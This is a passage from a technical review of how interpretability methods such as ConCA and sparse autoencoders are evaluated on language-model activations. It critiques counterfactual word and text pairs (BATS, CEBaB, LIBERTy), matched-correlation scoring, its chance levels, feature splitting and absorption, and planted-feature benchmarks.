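The German example shows how an impure pair can distort a score. German nouns begin with a capital letter and French ones usually don't, so a probe trained on such pairs can't separate language from capitalization. Suppose its output is twice the language plus the capitalization, with each coded as +1 or −1. On texts where the two vary independently, a feature for language alone would have a correlation of 2/√5, or 0.89, with this output. A feature that mixed the two in the same proportion would have a correlation of 1, so the tester would conclude that it was better. The set's 27 relations also include letter case and number. Its assumption that each pair differs in only one concept therefore fails for "ami" and "Freund", which also differ in case, and for "bus" and "seats", which also differ in number.

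The official label fits "bad" and "terrible", because "terrible" is the rarer word. The pair would fit just as well under the BATS relation for intensity, which has the example "cry" and "scream". Pairs that differ in frequency but not in intensity would separate the two readings. "Start" and "commence" are a candidate, but "commence" is also more formal.

A more serious problem with "ant" and "black" is that they aren't two values of one concept. A counterfactual pair for colour would be "a black ant" and "a red ant". A probe trained to separate a list of things from a list of colours will learn to recognise colour words, or perhaps just adjectives, and doesn't need information about which colour belongs to which thing. Similarly, a probe trained on countries and their capitals learns to distinguish country names from city names. These may be good concepts, but they aren't the relations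 the probes are labelled with.

Liu and colleagues argue that the set, though small, is enough to distinguish between methods. That may be true even if many pairs differ in more than one concept, since a method that recovers mixtures of concepts well might also recover single concepts well. But a high score for the relation from frequent to infrequent words would not show that the method had found word frequency.

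### Why clean pairs are rare

More careful selection would remove some of these faults, but others come from language itself.

Many concepts can't change alone because one implies another, as "spaniel" implies "dog". Park and colleagues call two concepts "causally separable" if every combination of their values makes sense. Language and gender are separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. The changes from English to French and from English to Russian are not, because a word can't become both French and Russian. Park and colleagues also count verb tense and noun number as inseparable, because they apply to different kinds of words.

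Changing one concept in a sentence can require changing several words to keep it grammatical. Making "The dog chases its tail" plural gives "The dogs chase their tails", which differs in four of the five words. A feature that only detected the word "their" would respond to this pair just as a feature for the plural should. Keeping "chases" would avoid one of these changes, but then the sentences would also differ in whether they are grammatical.

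Changing one concept may also make a text less plausible, or false. Park and colleagues give the example of "He is the monarch of England" and "She is the monarch of England". When their paper appeared in November 2023, England had had a king for more than a year, so the pair differed in truth as well as gender. They concede that suitable pairs of prompts are hard to find in practice, so they derived the directions for prompts mathematically from pairs of single words.

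Single words can be ambiguous because they have no context. "Walks", for example, can be a verb or a noun. For the grammatical relations in BATS, Gladkova and colleagues therefore excluded any word that the dictionary database WordNet lists under more than one part of speech. They couldn't do the same for the relations about meaning, because "dog" and "cat" are also verbs in WordNet, and a list of unambiguous animals would consist mostly of rare words like "aardvark". They did not claim that BATS was free of inconsistencies, and said that no dictionary ever will be.

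For some concepts, it is unclear what the second text in the pair should be. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of being about an animal, which has no natural opposite. Replacing "dog" with "table" would remove the animal, but also everything else about the dog. Lee and colleagues make the same point about a well-known feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, since replacing that bridge with the Brooklyn Bridge changes the city, the colour and the age. *Intricacies of feature geometry in large language models* argues that pairs of single tokens can't define sycophancy or truthfulness. A reply is sycophantic only in relation to what the other person believes, so a test would need at least an exchange between two people.

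Finally, readers disagree about a concept's value in a text. In "The waiter brought every course within minutes", one reader may see praise for the service and another a complaint about being rushed. If an editor rewrites the sentence to make the service negative, the concept changes for the first reader but not for the second. A split vote can reflect this kind of disagreement, but it can also come from carelessness or unclear instructions, and the votes alone don't show which. So it isn't safe to treat four votes out of five as a probability of 80%, the kind of graded target that ConCA's theory calls for.

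### Editing restaurant reviews

Whole texts let a tester study concepts that no single word can express. CEBaB, which Abraham and colleagues published in 2022, consists of restaurant reviews and human-edited versions of them. Each edit changes what the review conveys about one of four concepts: food, service, ambiance or noise.

CEBaB tests methods that explain why a model made a prediction. Suppose a sentiment model predicts four stars for a review, then two stars after an editor changes the review to say the food was bad. The two-star drop estimates how much the description of the food affected the model's prediction. CEBaB scores an explanation method by how closely it predicts this effect. Many popular methods did no better than a simple baseline that looked for an existing review with similar concept values.

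*LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) criticizes this design on several grounds. The reviews are short and simple, and there are only four concepts, with simple relationships between them. The main objection is that an edited review is a person's guess at what the diner would have written. A diner who got a bad meal might also have been less forgiving about the noise. If an editor changes only the words about food, the two reviews differ only in what they say about food, but the edited one may not be what the diner would have written after a worse meal.

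A counterfactual pair can change only one property of the text, or it can change one fact about the world, with the text reflecting all the consequences. A test of extracted features needs pairs of the first kind. CEBaB's editors try to write such pairs. LIBERTy, a benchmark of three datasets with pairs written by a language model, has pairs of the second kind.

### How LIBERTy makes a pair

One example in LIBERTy is an interview between a personnel officer and a nurse called James, a 43-year-old African American man in a psychiatric department. Before any text exists, a causal graph specifies which characteristics influence which others, and each characteristic has an equation. The one for the department is

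department = round(0.5 × gender + 0.4 × race + 0.4 + noise)

Gender is 0 for female and 1 for male, and race is 0 for African American. The departments are family practice (0), intensive care (1), psychiatric (2) and emergency (3). The noise is a random number that stands for everything else that might influence where this nurse works. Any value between 0.6 and 1.1 is consistent with the example. With a noise of 0.8, the sum is 0.5 + 0 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.7, which rounds to 2, the psychiatric department.

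The language model GPT-4o then writes the interview. Its instructions include the full list of characteristics, a template with the questions, and a persona, which in this example includes learning Spanish after turning 40.

To create the partner text, Toker and colleagues keep the noise, the template and the persona, set gender to 0 and run the equations again. The sum for the department is now 1.2, which rounds to 1, so the nurse works in intensive care. Gender also enters the equations for the nursing licence and for seniority, but neither changes here. GPT-4o then writes a new interview from the new list. In both rounds it picks the most probable next token at each step. If it sampled at random, changing one characteristic would often produce an entirely new story.

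Models have to predict the nurse's experience of violence at work, which this dataset also determines with an equation. When the noise in this equation is set to its average value, James is in the category "physical violence" and the woman is in "verbal violence". Half of the difference comes directly from gender and half from the change of department.

A pair for gender therefore changes two concepts by design. The two interviews also differ in ways that the graph doesn't cover, and a sensitive extraction method would detect those differences as well. James has a name, while the woman is called only "Nurse". Some questions come in a different order. James first trained for a higher licence and then found his calling in his present one, whereas the woman chose hers to get into the field quickly.

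Toker and colleagues call these pairs "silver". The pairs are exact by the rules of the graph, because the equations and the fixed noise completely determine each text's partner. But the graph is a simplification and the texts are synthetic, so the researchers don't claim to know what a real nurse would have said, which would be the gold standard.

### What LIBERTy measures and what it found

The interviews are the largest of the three datasets, with 1,317 pairs. Another has 932 pairs of forum posts in which people describe their symptoms, and the model has to name the disease. The third has 998 pairs of personal statements from job applicants, whose quality the model has to judge. The texts average 311 to 351 words, and each graph has at least eight concepts.

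LIBERTy scores explanations in two ways. The error distance measures how far the predicted effect of a change is from the actual difference in the model's output, with 0 as a perfect score. Order-faithfulness measures only whether the explanation ranks the effects of two changes correctly. For example, if changing a nurse's gender raises the predicted probability of violence by 0.30 and changing the age raises it by 0.10, an explanation that gives 0.06 and 0.02 greatly underestimates both effects but still gets a perfect order-faithfulness score. Order-faithfulness is useful for methods whose scores have no natural scale. Random guessing would get about half of the comparisons right.

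Toker and colleagues tested eight explanation methods on five models. The best method searched for similar texts that already had the desired value of the concept, and judged similarity with a model trained on the same prediction task. Its error distance was 0.34 and its order-faithfulness was 0.74. Asking a language model to write the counterfactual text did much worse, with an error distance of 0.55 and an order-faithfulness of 0.49, which is no better than chance.

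On CEBaB, by contrast, counterfactuals written by language models had beaten matching. Toker and colleagues suggest that people and language models edit short texts in much the same way, so CEBaB partly rewards imitating human editing. This is plausible, but they didn't test it separately, and the datasets differ in length and subject too. Their choice of prompt may also have contributed a little to the difference, because in a smaller trial, a prompt that told the model to keep all other concepts fixed scored slightly better than the one they used for the main comparison.

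The pairs can also show how strongly a model reacts to a concept. When judging job applicants, GPT-4o generally reacted less to gender, race and age than the equations for the data would justify, which Toker and colleagues attribute to training intended to reduce bias. In the nurse interviews, however, it reacted more strongly to race than the equations would justify.

None of these scores measures concept recovery, because an explanation method can score well in LIBERTy by predicting how a model's output will change, without finding any feature in the activations. Toker and colleagues say they don't claim to reveal how language models represent concepts internally. The framework could still supply texts for testing concept recovery, because it records the value of every concept in both members of a pair. To isolate gender, a tester would set the department to the same value in both texts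 instead of letting the equations update it. The pair would then differ in one listed concept, although GPT-4o could still change the name, the order of the questions and the nurse's life story.

### How good are pairs written by a language model?

Toker and colleagues had 13 people evaluate 349 single texts and 312 pairs. On average, the raters found 94.2% of the intended concept values in the texts, either stated outright or clearly implied. They found 100% in the symptom posts but only 84.7% in the job applications, which Toker and colleagues suspect is because GPT-4o filters socially sensitive details more heavily. Roughly one in seven of the labelled values in the job applications was therefore not recognisable in the text, and a feature that correctly did not activate for such a value would be penalised.

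Agreement between raters on whether a value was present averaged 0.91, but the answer was nearly always yes, so two raters who said yes out of habit would also agree most of the time. On the five-point scales for qualities such as fluency and consistency, two raters differed by half a point on average.

The raters judged how likely it was that the same person had written the second text of each pair in a parallel world where the concept had a different value. The average rating was 4.44 out of 5, and Toker and colleagues conclude from it that people perceive the pairs as realistic variants that differ in only one concept. The ratings support the claim that the pairs are realistic, but the raters were not asked whether anything besides the concept had changed.

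One of the published pairs of symptom posts clearly differs in more than the intended concept. The only intended change was to remove a slight general weakness. The second post drops the sentence about feeling tired, but it adds one about helping patients develop coping mechanisms. It also adds that the writer finds it hard to keep up with the "youthful energy" of a niece and nephew, which sounds a lot like weakness.

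## Matching extracted features to concepts and scoring the match

Extracted features have no names, so even a tester who knows the tense of every word in a test has to decide which of several thousand features to compare with tense and how to score the match. ConCA's evaluation uses correlations both to choose the feature and to score the match.

### The steps of ConCA's evaluation

Liu and colleagues set out their procedure as an algorithm with five steps:

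1. Train a probe for each of the 27 word relations on the model's last-layer activations. For "accept" and "accepted", the probe learns to tell base forms from past forms. Its output is a logit, the log-odds of the past form. The logits are the ground truth.
2. Run the same activations through ConCA or an SAE, which gives 32,768 feature values each time, and apply the exponential function to every value.
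3. Calculate the Pearson correlation between each feature and the logits. It is 1 if the two lie exactly on a rising straight line, 0 if they have no linear relationship and −1 if the line falls.
4. Assign a different feature to each concept so that the total correlation is as high as possible. A standard method called the Hungarian algorithm does this.
5. Average the correlations of the 27 assigned pairs.

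The result is the matched correlation. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) traces this kind of score to a 2016 paper by Hyvärinen and Morioka on recovering hidden signals. As a fair score should, the matched correlation ignores the order of the features and, because it uses correlation, their scale and any added constant.

The paper's steps cannot work as written because they produce only one correlation per feature, and the assignment needs one for every pair of concept and feature (a 27 × 32,768 table). The steps keep one logit per relation, which gives a single column of 27 numbers from 27 different probes. The code presumably computes the full table from lists of words, but the paper does not specify which words go into each correlation.

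### Assigning features to concepts

A small example shows what the assignment does. Suppose there are three concepts and three features, with these correlations:

| | Feature A | Feature B | Feature C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past tense | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Plural | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Capital letter | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.80 |

Always taking the highest remaining correlation would pair C with the capital letter and A with the past tense. B would be left with the plural, at 0.20, and the average would be 0.57. The Hungarian algorithm pairs B with the past tense and A with the plural, which raises the average to (0.60 + 0.65 + 0.80) / 3 = 0.68. With three concepts, one can check all six assignments by hand. The algorithm finds the best assignment without trying them all, which would take far too long with 27 concepts and 32,768 features.

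Feature A mixes tense and number but still adds 0.65 to the total. A more extreme method might return only the sum and the difference of tense and number. If the two concepts are independent and have equal variance, each of these features has an absolute correlation of 1/√2, or about 0.71, with each concept. The matched correlation is therefore 0.71, even though the method has not separated the two concepts at all.

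Correlated concepts can make this worse. In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) built features directly from known hidden factors, without training anything, so any error had to come from the score itself. When the factors were strongly correlated, features that mixed them reached a matched correlation of up to 0.97. If two concepts nearly always occur together, most mixtures of them resemble both. The logits of ConCA's overlapping verb relations may well be correlated too.

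### The published scores

Liu and colleagues tested three versions of ConCA and three kinds of SAE on five models. The ConCA versions differ in how they put feature values on a common scale. Layer normalization does this across all the features of one token, group normalization within groups of features, and batch normalization for each feature across many tokens. Among the SAEs, top-k keeps the 32 largest values for each token, batch top-k keeps an average of 32 values per token, and p-annealing uses a sparsity penalty that changes during training.

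| Method | Pythia-70M | Pythia-1.4B | Pythia-2.8B | Gemma 3 1B | Qwen3 1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConCA, layer normalization | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| ConCA, group normalization | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| ConCA, batch normalization | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| SAE, p-annealing | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| SAE, top-k | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
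| SAE, batch top-k | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.69 |

Liu and colleagues summarize this as roughly 0.70–0.80 for ConCA and 0.60–0.70 for SAEs, and attribute the gap mainly to ConCA's theoretical grounding. The table gives reason to doubt that explanation. ConCA with batch normalization meets all of the theory's requirements, including an encoder without a ReLU and a sparsity penalty on transformed values, but it scores about the same as the p-annealing SAE, and slightly lower on Qwen3. Switching ConCA from batch to layer normalization raises its score by 0.04–0.09. Liu and colleagues did not test an SAE with layer normalization, so normalization might account for much of ConCA's lead.

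They also varied the weight of ConCA's sparsity penalty from 0.1 down to 0.00005 on Pythia-70M, and the matched correlation stayed at about 0.72–0.74 for all versions except those with batch normalization. This result is harder to reconcile with the theory, because sparsity is supposed to separate the concepts from their mixtures. Either sparsity contributes little here, perhaps because normalization limits the penalty's effect, or the score is not sensitive enough to detect the difference.

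ConCA also scored higher on the artificial language with five concepts, 0.81 against 0.64 for a p-annealing SAE. The ground truth was again the output of probes.

### Can the probes serve as ground truth?

Liu and colleagues justify the probes with ConCA's formula. If a pair differs in only one concept, a linear classifier should be able to recover that concept's probability. Their proof requires the classifier's weights to pass this concept through correctly, but not to cancel the other concepts. The probe learns from single words rather than from the differences within pairs, and words such as "accepted" and "added" differ in many ways unrelated to tense.

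A probe can also separate its training words perfectly without learning anything general. In a space of d dimensions, a flat boundary can separate up to d + 1 points however they are labelled, provided that they are in general position, meaning that they have no special alignment. In a plane, for example, a straight line can split the corners of a triangle in every possible way. Activations in Pythia-70M have 512 entries, so the limit is 513 words. The largest relation, German to Spanish, has 228 pairs, or 456 words, and most relations have about 100. A probe could therefore fit these words perfectly even with shuffled labels.

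Testing whether the probe has learned the concept requires words it did not see in training. The printed algorithm does not hold any out. Liu and colleagues held out 30% of the words in a separate check of how closely activations determine concepts, but they measured the probe's uncertainty, which can be low even when the probe is wrong. The check therefore needs accuracy figures as well.

Even if the probe overfits, a high score would still mean that the feature separates past forms from base forms, because a probe that has memorized the true labels gives high logits to past forms and low logits to base forms. But differences in logits among the past forms may then reflect chance details of how the probe fit the data, so the test would lose the graded target that sets ConCA's theory apart.

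#### The effect of the exponential

In their main text, Liu and colleagues describe correlating the logits with the extracted features, but the algorithm uses the exponentials of the features. Taking exponentials suits ConCA, whose features are meant to be log-probabilities, but it can badly distort the values of SAE features.

Suppose an SAE feature has the values 4, 6, 8 and 10 on four past forms and 0 on four base forms, and the probe's logits are 3 for the past forms and −3 for the base forms. The correlation between the feature's values and the logits is 0.91. The exponentials of the feature's values are about 55, 403, 2,981 and 22,026 for the past forms and 1 for the base forms. Because one value is now much larger than the rest, the correlation falls to 0.44. If the feature's values on the past forms were ten times smaller, from 0.4 to 1, the correlation after the exponential would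 be 0.85.

The score would then depend on the feature's scale, which is arbitrary. This could put SAEs at a disadvantage, since layer normalization keeps ConCA's typical values moderate. The effect on the published scores depends on the scale of those SAEs' features and on whether the code really applies the exponential. Repeating the comparison without the exponential would show how large the effect is. So would using a rank correlation, one of the versions that Joshi and colleagues study, because it depends only on the order of the values, which the exponential doesn't change.

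### What unrelated features would score

On a short list of words, some features will correlate with a concept by chance, and the assignment picks the highest correlation among 32,768 features. We calculated the following estimate of the chance level ourselves; it does not come from Liu and colleagues.

Take a feature that has nothing to do with the concept, and measure its correlation r with the logits on n words. The inverse hyperbolic tangent of r is then approximately normally distributed around 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√(n − 3). The largest of 32,768 independent draws from a standard normal distribution is 4.15 on average. The best correlation among the unrelated features should therefore be about

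r ≈ tanh(4.15/√(n − 3))

| Words in each correlation (n) | When this would apply | Chance level |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | One row per relation, as in the printed algorithm | 0.69 |
| 100 | A relation with 50 pairs, scored on its own words | 0.40 |
| 1,000 | A larger test | 0.13 |
| 4,048 | All words from the 2,024 pairs together | 0.07 |

The one-to-one rule hardly changes these figures, because the 27 concepts rarely share the same best match by chance. If Liu and colleagues scored every relation on its own words, the chance level would average about 0.38 over the 27 relations and would be 0.95 for the pronoun relation, which has only eight words.

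The formula assumes that the features are independent of one another, vary from word to word and are roughly normally distributed. Real features break all three assumptions. Features that resemble each other amount to fewer independent draws, which lowers the chance level, while the exponential produces extreme values that the formula does not cover. Sparsity also lowers the chance level, because features that are never active can't match anything. A top-k SAE with 32 active features per token can have at most 27 × 32 = 864 different features active on 27 words. ConCA with layer normalization gives all 32,768 features a value on every word, so it may have a higher chance level than the SAE, in which case part of its lead would be due to chance.

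Chance alone would not explain the published scores, because they rise with the size of the Pythia models for every method. If each correlation covers thousands of words, chance has little effect on the scores. The code would show which words Liu and colleagues used. A permutation test would measure the chance level without any of the assumptions above. The test repeats the whole matching procedure several hundred times, shuffling the logits among the words each time, to see what scores arise when the features and the concepts are unrelated.

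Joshi and colleagues similarly derived that the matched correlation for random features grows roughly like √((2 log m)/n), where m is the number of features and n the number of samples. In one setting with twice as many samples as features, pure noise scored 0.83. They recommend reporting the score of random features next to every result, which seems right. They also offer a rule of thumb that the score is unreliable once m/n reaches about 0.1. This is less convincing for large dictionaries, because their formula depends on m only through its logarithm. With 32,768 features and 4,048 words, m/n is about 8, but the formula gives a correlation of only 0.07.

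Another remedy is to choose the features on one set of texts and score them on another. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) does this, with a second set in which the concepts vary independently. A feature chosen because of a chance correlation on the first set should have a correlation near 0 on the second.

### When a concept has more than one feature

One-to-one matching assumes that a good method has exactly one feature for each concept. SAEs often depart from this in two ways. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied both in *A is for Absorption*, using a simple concept, the first letter of a word. They prompted Gemma-2-2B for a word's first letter and examined the activations at the word itself. The correct answer is always clear, so it is easy to see when a feature fails to activate on a word it should.

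#### Splitting

Splitting happens when several features divide a concept between them. One SAE had a feature for tokens starting with a lower-case "l" and another for tokens starting with a capital "L". Chanin and colleagues don't regard this as a problem in itself, since both features are easy to understand and either division may be useful.

Splitting a concept between two features lowers the score. Suppose half the words in a test start with "L" in either form, and each of the two features is active on a different half of these words. Each feature has a correlation of 0.58 with the concept, although together they identify it perfectly. One-to-one matching can use only one of them, so this clean split scores 0.58, which is lower than the 0.71 for the mixtures of tense and number.

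The same rule is a problem when relations overlap. Three of ConCA's verb relations involve the past form, but a method with one excellent past-tense feature could match it to only one of them, so it might score lower than a method with three slightly different copies of that feature.

Matching can also produce pairs that make no sense. *SEMASIA* (2026) describes an attempt to match groups of images between two models. Digits took up a different number of groups in each model, so the Hungarian algorithm had to pair a group of digits with a group of natural images.

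#### Absorption

Absorption is harder to notice. In one SAE, feature 6510 was active on most tokens starting with "S", but not on "short", where feature 1085 was active instead. Feature 1085 responds to variants of the word "short", such as "SHORT".

Chanin and colleagues showed that feature 1085 had taken over the first-letter information. Its direction aligned with the "S" probe only about a fifth as well as feature 6510's did, but it was about five times as active on "short", so it contributed a similar amount. Removing feature 1085 sharply reduced the model's preference for the answer "S", but removing it had little effect if they first deleted the part of its direction that pointed along the probe.

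The sparsity penalty explains why this happens. Every "short" starts with "S", so an ideal SAE would need two active features for that word. If their directions are perpendicular and each has a strength of 1, the penalty is proportional to 2. A single feature that combines the two directions rebuilds the activation equally well with a strength of only √2, about 1.41. In a small simulation with four planted directions, Chanin and colleagues found that an SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently. When one direction could occur only together with another, the SAE learned the combined direction, and the feature for the more general concept stopped activating whenever the more specific concept was present.

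To measure absorption, they looked for words on which none of the features for a letter activated but a probe still identified the letter. They then tested whether a single other feature, aligned with the probe, had by far the largest effect on the model's answer. The absorption rate is the number of such cases divided by the number of words that the probe classified correctly. Absorption occurred in every SAE they tested, and wider and sparser SAEs generally had more of it. The criteria are strict, so the true rate is probably higher. They could not apply the measure beyond layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then the model has moved the information to a later token. The measure would therefore not work at the last layer, whose activations ConCA's evaluation uses.

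Such gaps lower the correlation, but not by much. If half the words have the concept and a feature misses one in five of those words but makes no other mistakes, the correlation is still 0.82, higher than any score in ConCA's comparison. The correlation also doesn't distinguish a feature that is slightly noisy everywhere from one that consistently misses certain words, a difference that matters to anyone who wants to use the feature as a detector.

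### Scores that allow several features per concept

One way to handle splitting is to train a probe on a few extracted features. Chanin and colleagues start with the best single feature for a letter, then allow the probe one more at a time. They score the probe by F1, which combines precision (the share of the probe's positive answers that are correct) and recall (the share of true cases that it finds). If an added feature raises F1 by more than 0.03, they count it as part of a split. They chose this threshold by inspecting examples such as the two "L" features.

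Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) developed a similar score for vision models in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*. They used photographs that people had labelled for bird attributes or for the objects in a scene. They treat each feature as on or off. For each label, they pick the feature that best matches it, set aside the labelled images on which that feature is active, and pick another that best covers the rest. They stop after three features or when F1 stops improving. The chosen features together count as active on an image if any one of them is.

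Klotz and colleagues found that these groups scored higher than single features for every kind of SAE they tested. Some advantage is inevitable, because the procedure adds a feature only if the match improves. But the advantage remained after they subtracted the score that an untrained SAE reached with the same procedure.

The "any member" rule works for the two "L" features, but not for every split. Klotz and colleagues give the example of a "striped belly", with one feature for stripes and another for the belly. A bird has a striped belly only if both features are active, but both can also be active when the stripes are on its wings. The rule would count every bird with a visible belly as having a striped one. The score also treats features as on or off, ignoring how strongly they activate, so it could not test whether a feature follows a log-probability.

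A more permissive approach is to predict each concept from all the features together, using a linear regression, and report R², the share of the concept's variation that the prediction explains. Joshi and colleagues found that R² stayed near zero for random features, even where the matched correlation was high. But R² is also perfect when one feature is the sum of tense and number and another is their difference, since a regression can easily recover both concepts from them. A high R² therefore shows that the features contain the information, but not that the method has separated the concepts.

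The disentanglement score (DCI-D) is meant to measure separation without one-to-one matching. To compute it, researchers train a predictor for each concept and check whether each feature matters for predicting only one concept. In one test, Joshi and colleagues spread each concept over several features, so that no single feature was enough to recover it. The matched correlation fell from about 0.85 with two features per concept to 0.65 with ten, while the disentanglement score correctly stayed near 1. But for features that mixed concepts, the disentanglement score also rose from 0.42 to 0.80 as the number of features per concept grew from 1.5 to 10. The score can also be perfect when nine of ten concepts are missing. Joshi and colleagues conclude that none of the scores is reliable in every setting.

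Allowing several features per concept also removes the penalty for repetition. An SAE could return thousands of nearly identical features for a few common concepts, and each would be an excellent match. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore report a uniqueness score alongside F1 in their benchmark with planted features. They match each extracted feature to its closest planted feature, count the different planted features matched, and divide by the number of extracted features. If 4,000 extracted features match only 1,000 different planted ones, uniqueness is 0.25.

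A generous matching score can still be high for the wrong features. Klotz and colleagues checked their matches on pairs of images, before and after an image-editing model changed one attribute, such as the pattern on a bird's breast, or removed one kind of object. A correctly matched group of features should switch on when its attribute appears and off when it disappears. For top-k SAEs on the bird images, the matching score rose with the number of features up to 2,048, but the response to the edits peaked with far fewer features and then fell sharply. On the more complex scenes, SAEs with better group matches did not respond better to the edits, and those with better one-to-one matches tended to respond worse.

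## Tests in which the right answer is planted

Probes can only estimate which concepts an activation contains, so a matching score that relies on them inherits their errors. Researchers can avoid this by making the activations themselves. They choose a set of directions, add them in random combinations, train an SAE on the results and check whether it finds the directions they chose.

### Building activations from known features

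In February 2026, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso released SynthSAEBench, a standard test of this kind. It has 16,384 planted features, each of which is a direction in a space of 768 dimensions. A program produces each artificial activation in four steps:

1. It decides at random which features are on. The most common feature is on in 40% of activations and the rarest in 0.05%, with frequencies that fall off roughly as word frequencies do. Weak correlations make some features tend to occur together.
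2. It gives each of these features a strength, which averages between 4 and 5.
3. It applies a hierarchy, which switches some features off again.
4. It multiplies each remaining direction by its strength and adds up the results, plus a constant.

The hierarchy consists of 128 trees, each with one feature at the top, 4 children, 16 grandchildren and 64 great-grandchildren. The trees contain 10,880 features in total, and the other 5,504 stand alone. A child can be on only if its parent is on, just as a dog has to be an animal. Only one child of a parent can be on at a time, just as an animal can't be both a dog and a bird. A child's strength scales with its parent's, so if the parent is 20% stronger than usual, the child is too.

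The program switches off any child feature whose parent is off. This would make child features too rare, so the program first draws them with a higher probability. For example, if a feature should be on 2% of the time and its parent is on 10% of the time, the program draws the feature with a probability of 20%. On average, 34 features are on in each activation.

With so many directions in 768 dimensions, some must overlap. The cosine of the angle between two directions measures their overlap, and is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. Ignoring the sign, the average planted feature has a cosine of about 0.15 with its nearest neighbour. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features would be about equally crowded in Gemma-2-2B, whose activations have 2,304 entries. The numbers of features can differ this much because overlap depends mostly on the number of dimensions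 and only weakly on the number of features.

### Scoring directions

The benchmark's main score compares the direction w of each extracted feature with the direction d of each planted one. The Hungarian algorithm pairs them one to one, and the score is the average cosine of the pairs:

score = (1 / min(L, N)) Σ |w · d|

Here L is the number of extracted features and N is the number of planted ones. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend SAEs with 4,096 features, because they expect that SAEs for real language models also have fewer features than the true number. Such an SAE can match at most a quarter of the planted features. But the formula divides by the smaller of L and N, which is 4,096, so the 12,288 unmatched planted features do not lower the score.

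*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) includes an artificial "oracle" that contains only the 4,096 most common planted directions. It scores a perfect 1.0, but it would score 0.25 if the benchmark divided by all 16,384 planted directions. A high score on this benchmark is therefore no evidence that an SAE has found every planted direction.

The 35 trained SAEs in Chanin's study scored between 0.56 and 0.79. We estimate that random directions would score about 0.15, so these SAEs had clearly learned something, but it is harder to tell what from the average cosine. Like the matched correlation, this score would be 0.71 for an SAE that returned only the sums and differences of pairs of perpendicular features. An SAE that found two-thirds of its directions exactly and had random directions for the rest would score almost the same, 0.72, although someone who wanted to use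 the features would much prefer it.

For this reason, it also helps to look at the F1 score, which measures how well each extracted feature detects the planted feature closest to it in direction.

### How five kinds of SAE compare

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five kinds of SAE, at several levels of sparsity and with five random starting points each. Two were the standard kind, which has a sparsity penalty, and the batch top-k SAE. The third was the JumpReLU SAE, in which each feature has a learned threshold and stays at zero below it. The fourth, the Matryoshka SAE, is trained to rebuild the activation from its first 128 features, its first 512, its first 2,048 and all 4,096, which pushes general concepts into the early features. The fifth, the Matching Pursuit SAE, selects its active features one at a time.

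Matryoshka SAEs had the best cosine scores and the best F1, which peaked at about 0.88, although they rebuilt the activations poorly. Batch top-k and JumpReLU SAEs performed almost equally. Matching Pursuit SAEs rebuilt the activations best but did badly on both measures of recovery. Allowing more active features made detectors miss fewer cases but raise more false alarms.

Probes trained on the same artificial activations reached an average F1 of 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so the activations contained information that even the best SAE failed to isolate fully. The comparison is a little uneven, though. Each probe had its own tuned threshold, while an SAE feature counts as on whenever it is above zero, which favours the probes. But each probe had to detect an assigned feature, while each SAE feature was scored on whichever planted feature it resembled most, which favours the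 SAEs.

### Good reconstruction with the wrong features

A Matching Pursuit SAE finds the direction that best fits the activation, subtracts that direction's contribution, and repeats the search on the remainder. This fails in the pentagon when concepts 1 and 3 are both on, because their sum lies exactly along arrow 2. The sum's projection onto arrow 2 is 0.62, compared with 0.19 onto each of arrows 1 and 3. Matching Pursuit therefore chooses arrow 2 and reconstructs the activation perfectly, even though concept 2 is absent.

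To test whether overlap causes such errors on a larger scale, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536, with fewer dimensions producing more overlap. As overlap increased, the other SAEs explained less of the variance in the activations, but Matching Pursuit SAEs explained more, even as their cosine and F1 scores fell. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that these SAEs exploit accidental overlaps between directions. On a real language model, the same change would have looked like an improvement, because a researcher could have seen the better reconstruction but not the worse recovery.

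### Common and rare features

Korznikov and colleagues ran a simpler test, also published in February 2026, in which the planted features are 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions. The features have no hierarchy or correlations, and about 20 are active at a time. The researchers gave every SAE 3,200 features and a target of 20 active ones, so none could fail because it had too few features or the wrong sparsity setting.

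They ran the test in two versions. In one, all features were equally common. In the other, the most common features were on in about 6% of activations and the rarest in about one in 300,000.

| SAE type | Features recovered, equal frequencies | Features recovered, varied frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k | 99.9% | 43% |
| Batch top-k, JumpReLU, Matryoshka | Almost none | 7–9% |

When the features occurred equally often, the batch top-k SAE had a direction close to the correct one (a cosine above 0.8) for only 3 of the 3,200 features. Yet this SAE and the other two designs that failed still explained about 67% of the variance. The near-perfect result for top-k shows that the activations contained enough information to find the directions, so the other SAEs and their training were at fault.

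Korznikov and colleagues suggest that top-k did better because it limits active features more strictly, which allows fewer alternative solutions. If so, recovery in this test depended on the method's built-in assumptions, as we would expect from the identifiability results.

When features occurred at varied frequencies, which is more realistic, even top-k missed more than half of them. All four designs recovered mainly the most common features, because these matter most for reconstruction. The frequency distribution implies that the most common 8% of features make up about 55% of all occurrences, and the most common 43% make up about 99%. An SAE that ignores the rest therefore loses very little reconstruction accuracy. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, even though top-k found around five times as many features as the others, so explained variance could not be used to tell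 which SAE had the better features.

#### Does the winner stay the same?

Korznikov and colleagues advise against concluding from this that everyone should use top-k SAEs, because on activations from Gemma-2-2B, top-k SAEs with parts frozen at random values did about as well as fully trained ones. They think the advantage of top-k is an artefact of the simple setting. They may be right, but their evidence is weak. They themselves argue that the scores they used on real activations can't show whether an SAE has learned meaningful features, so those scores could have missed a real advantage.

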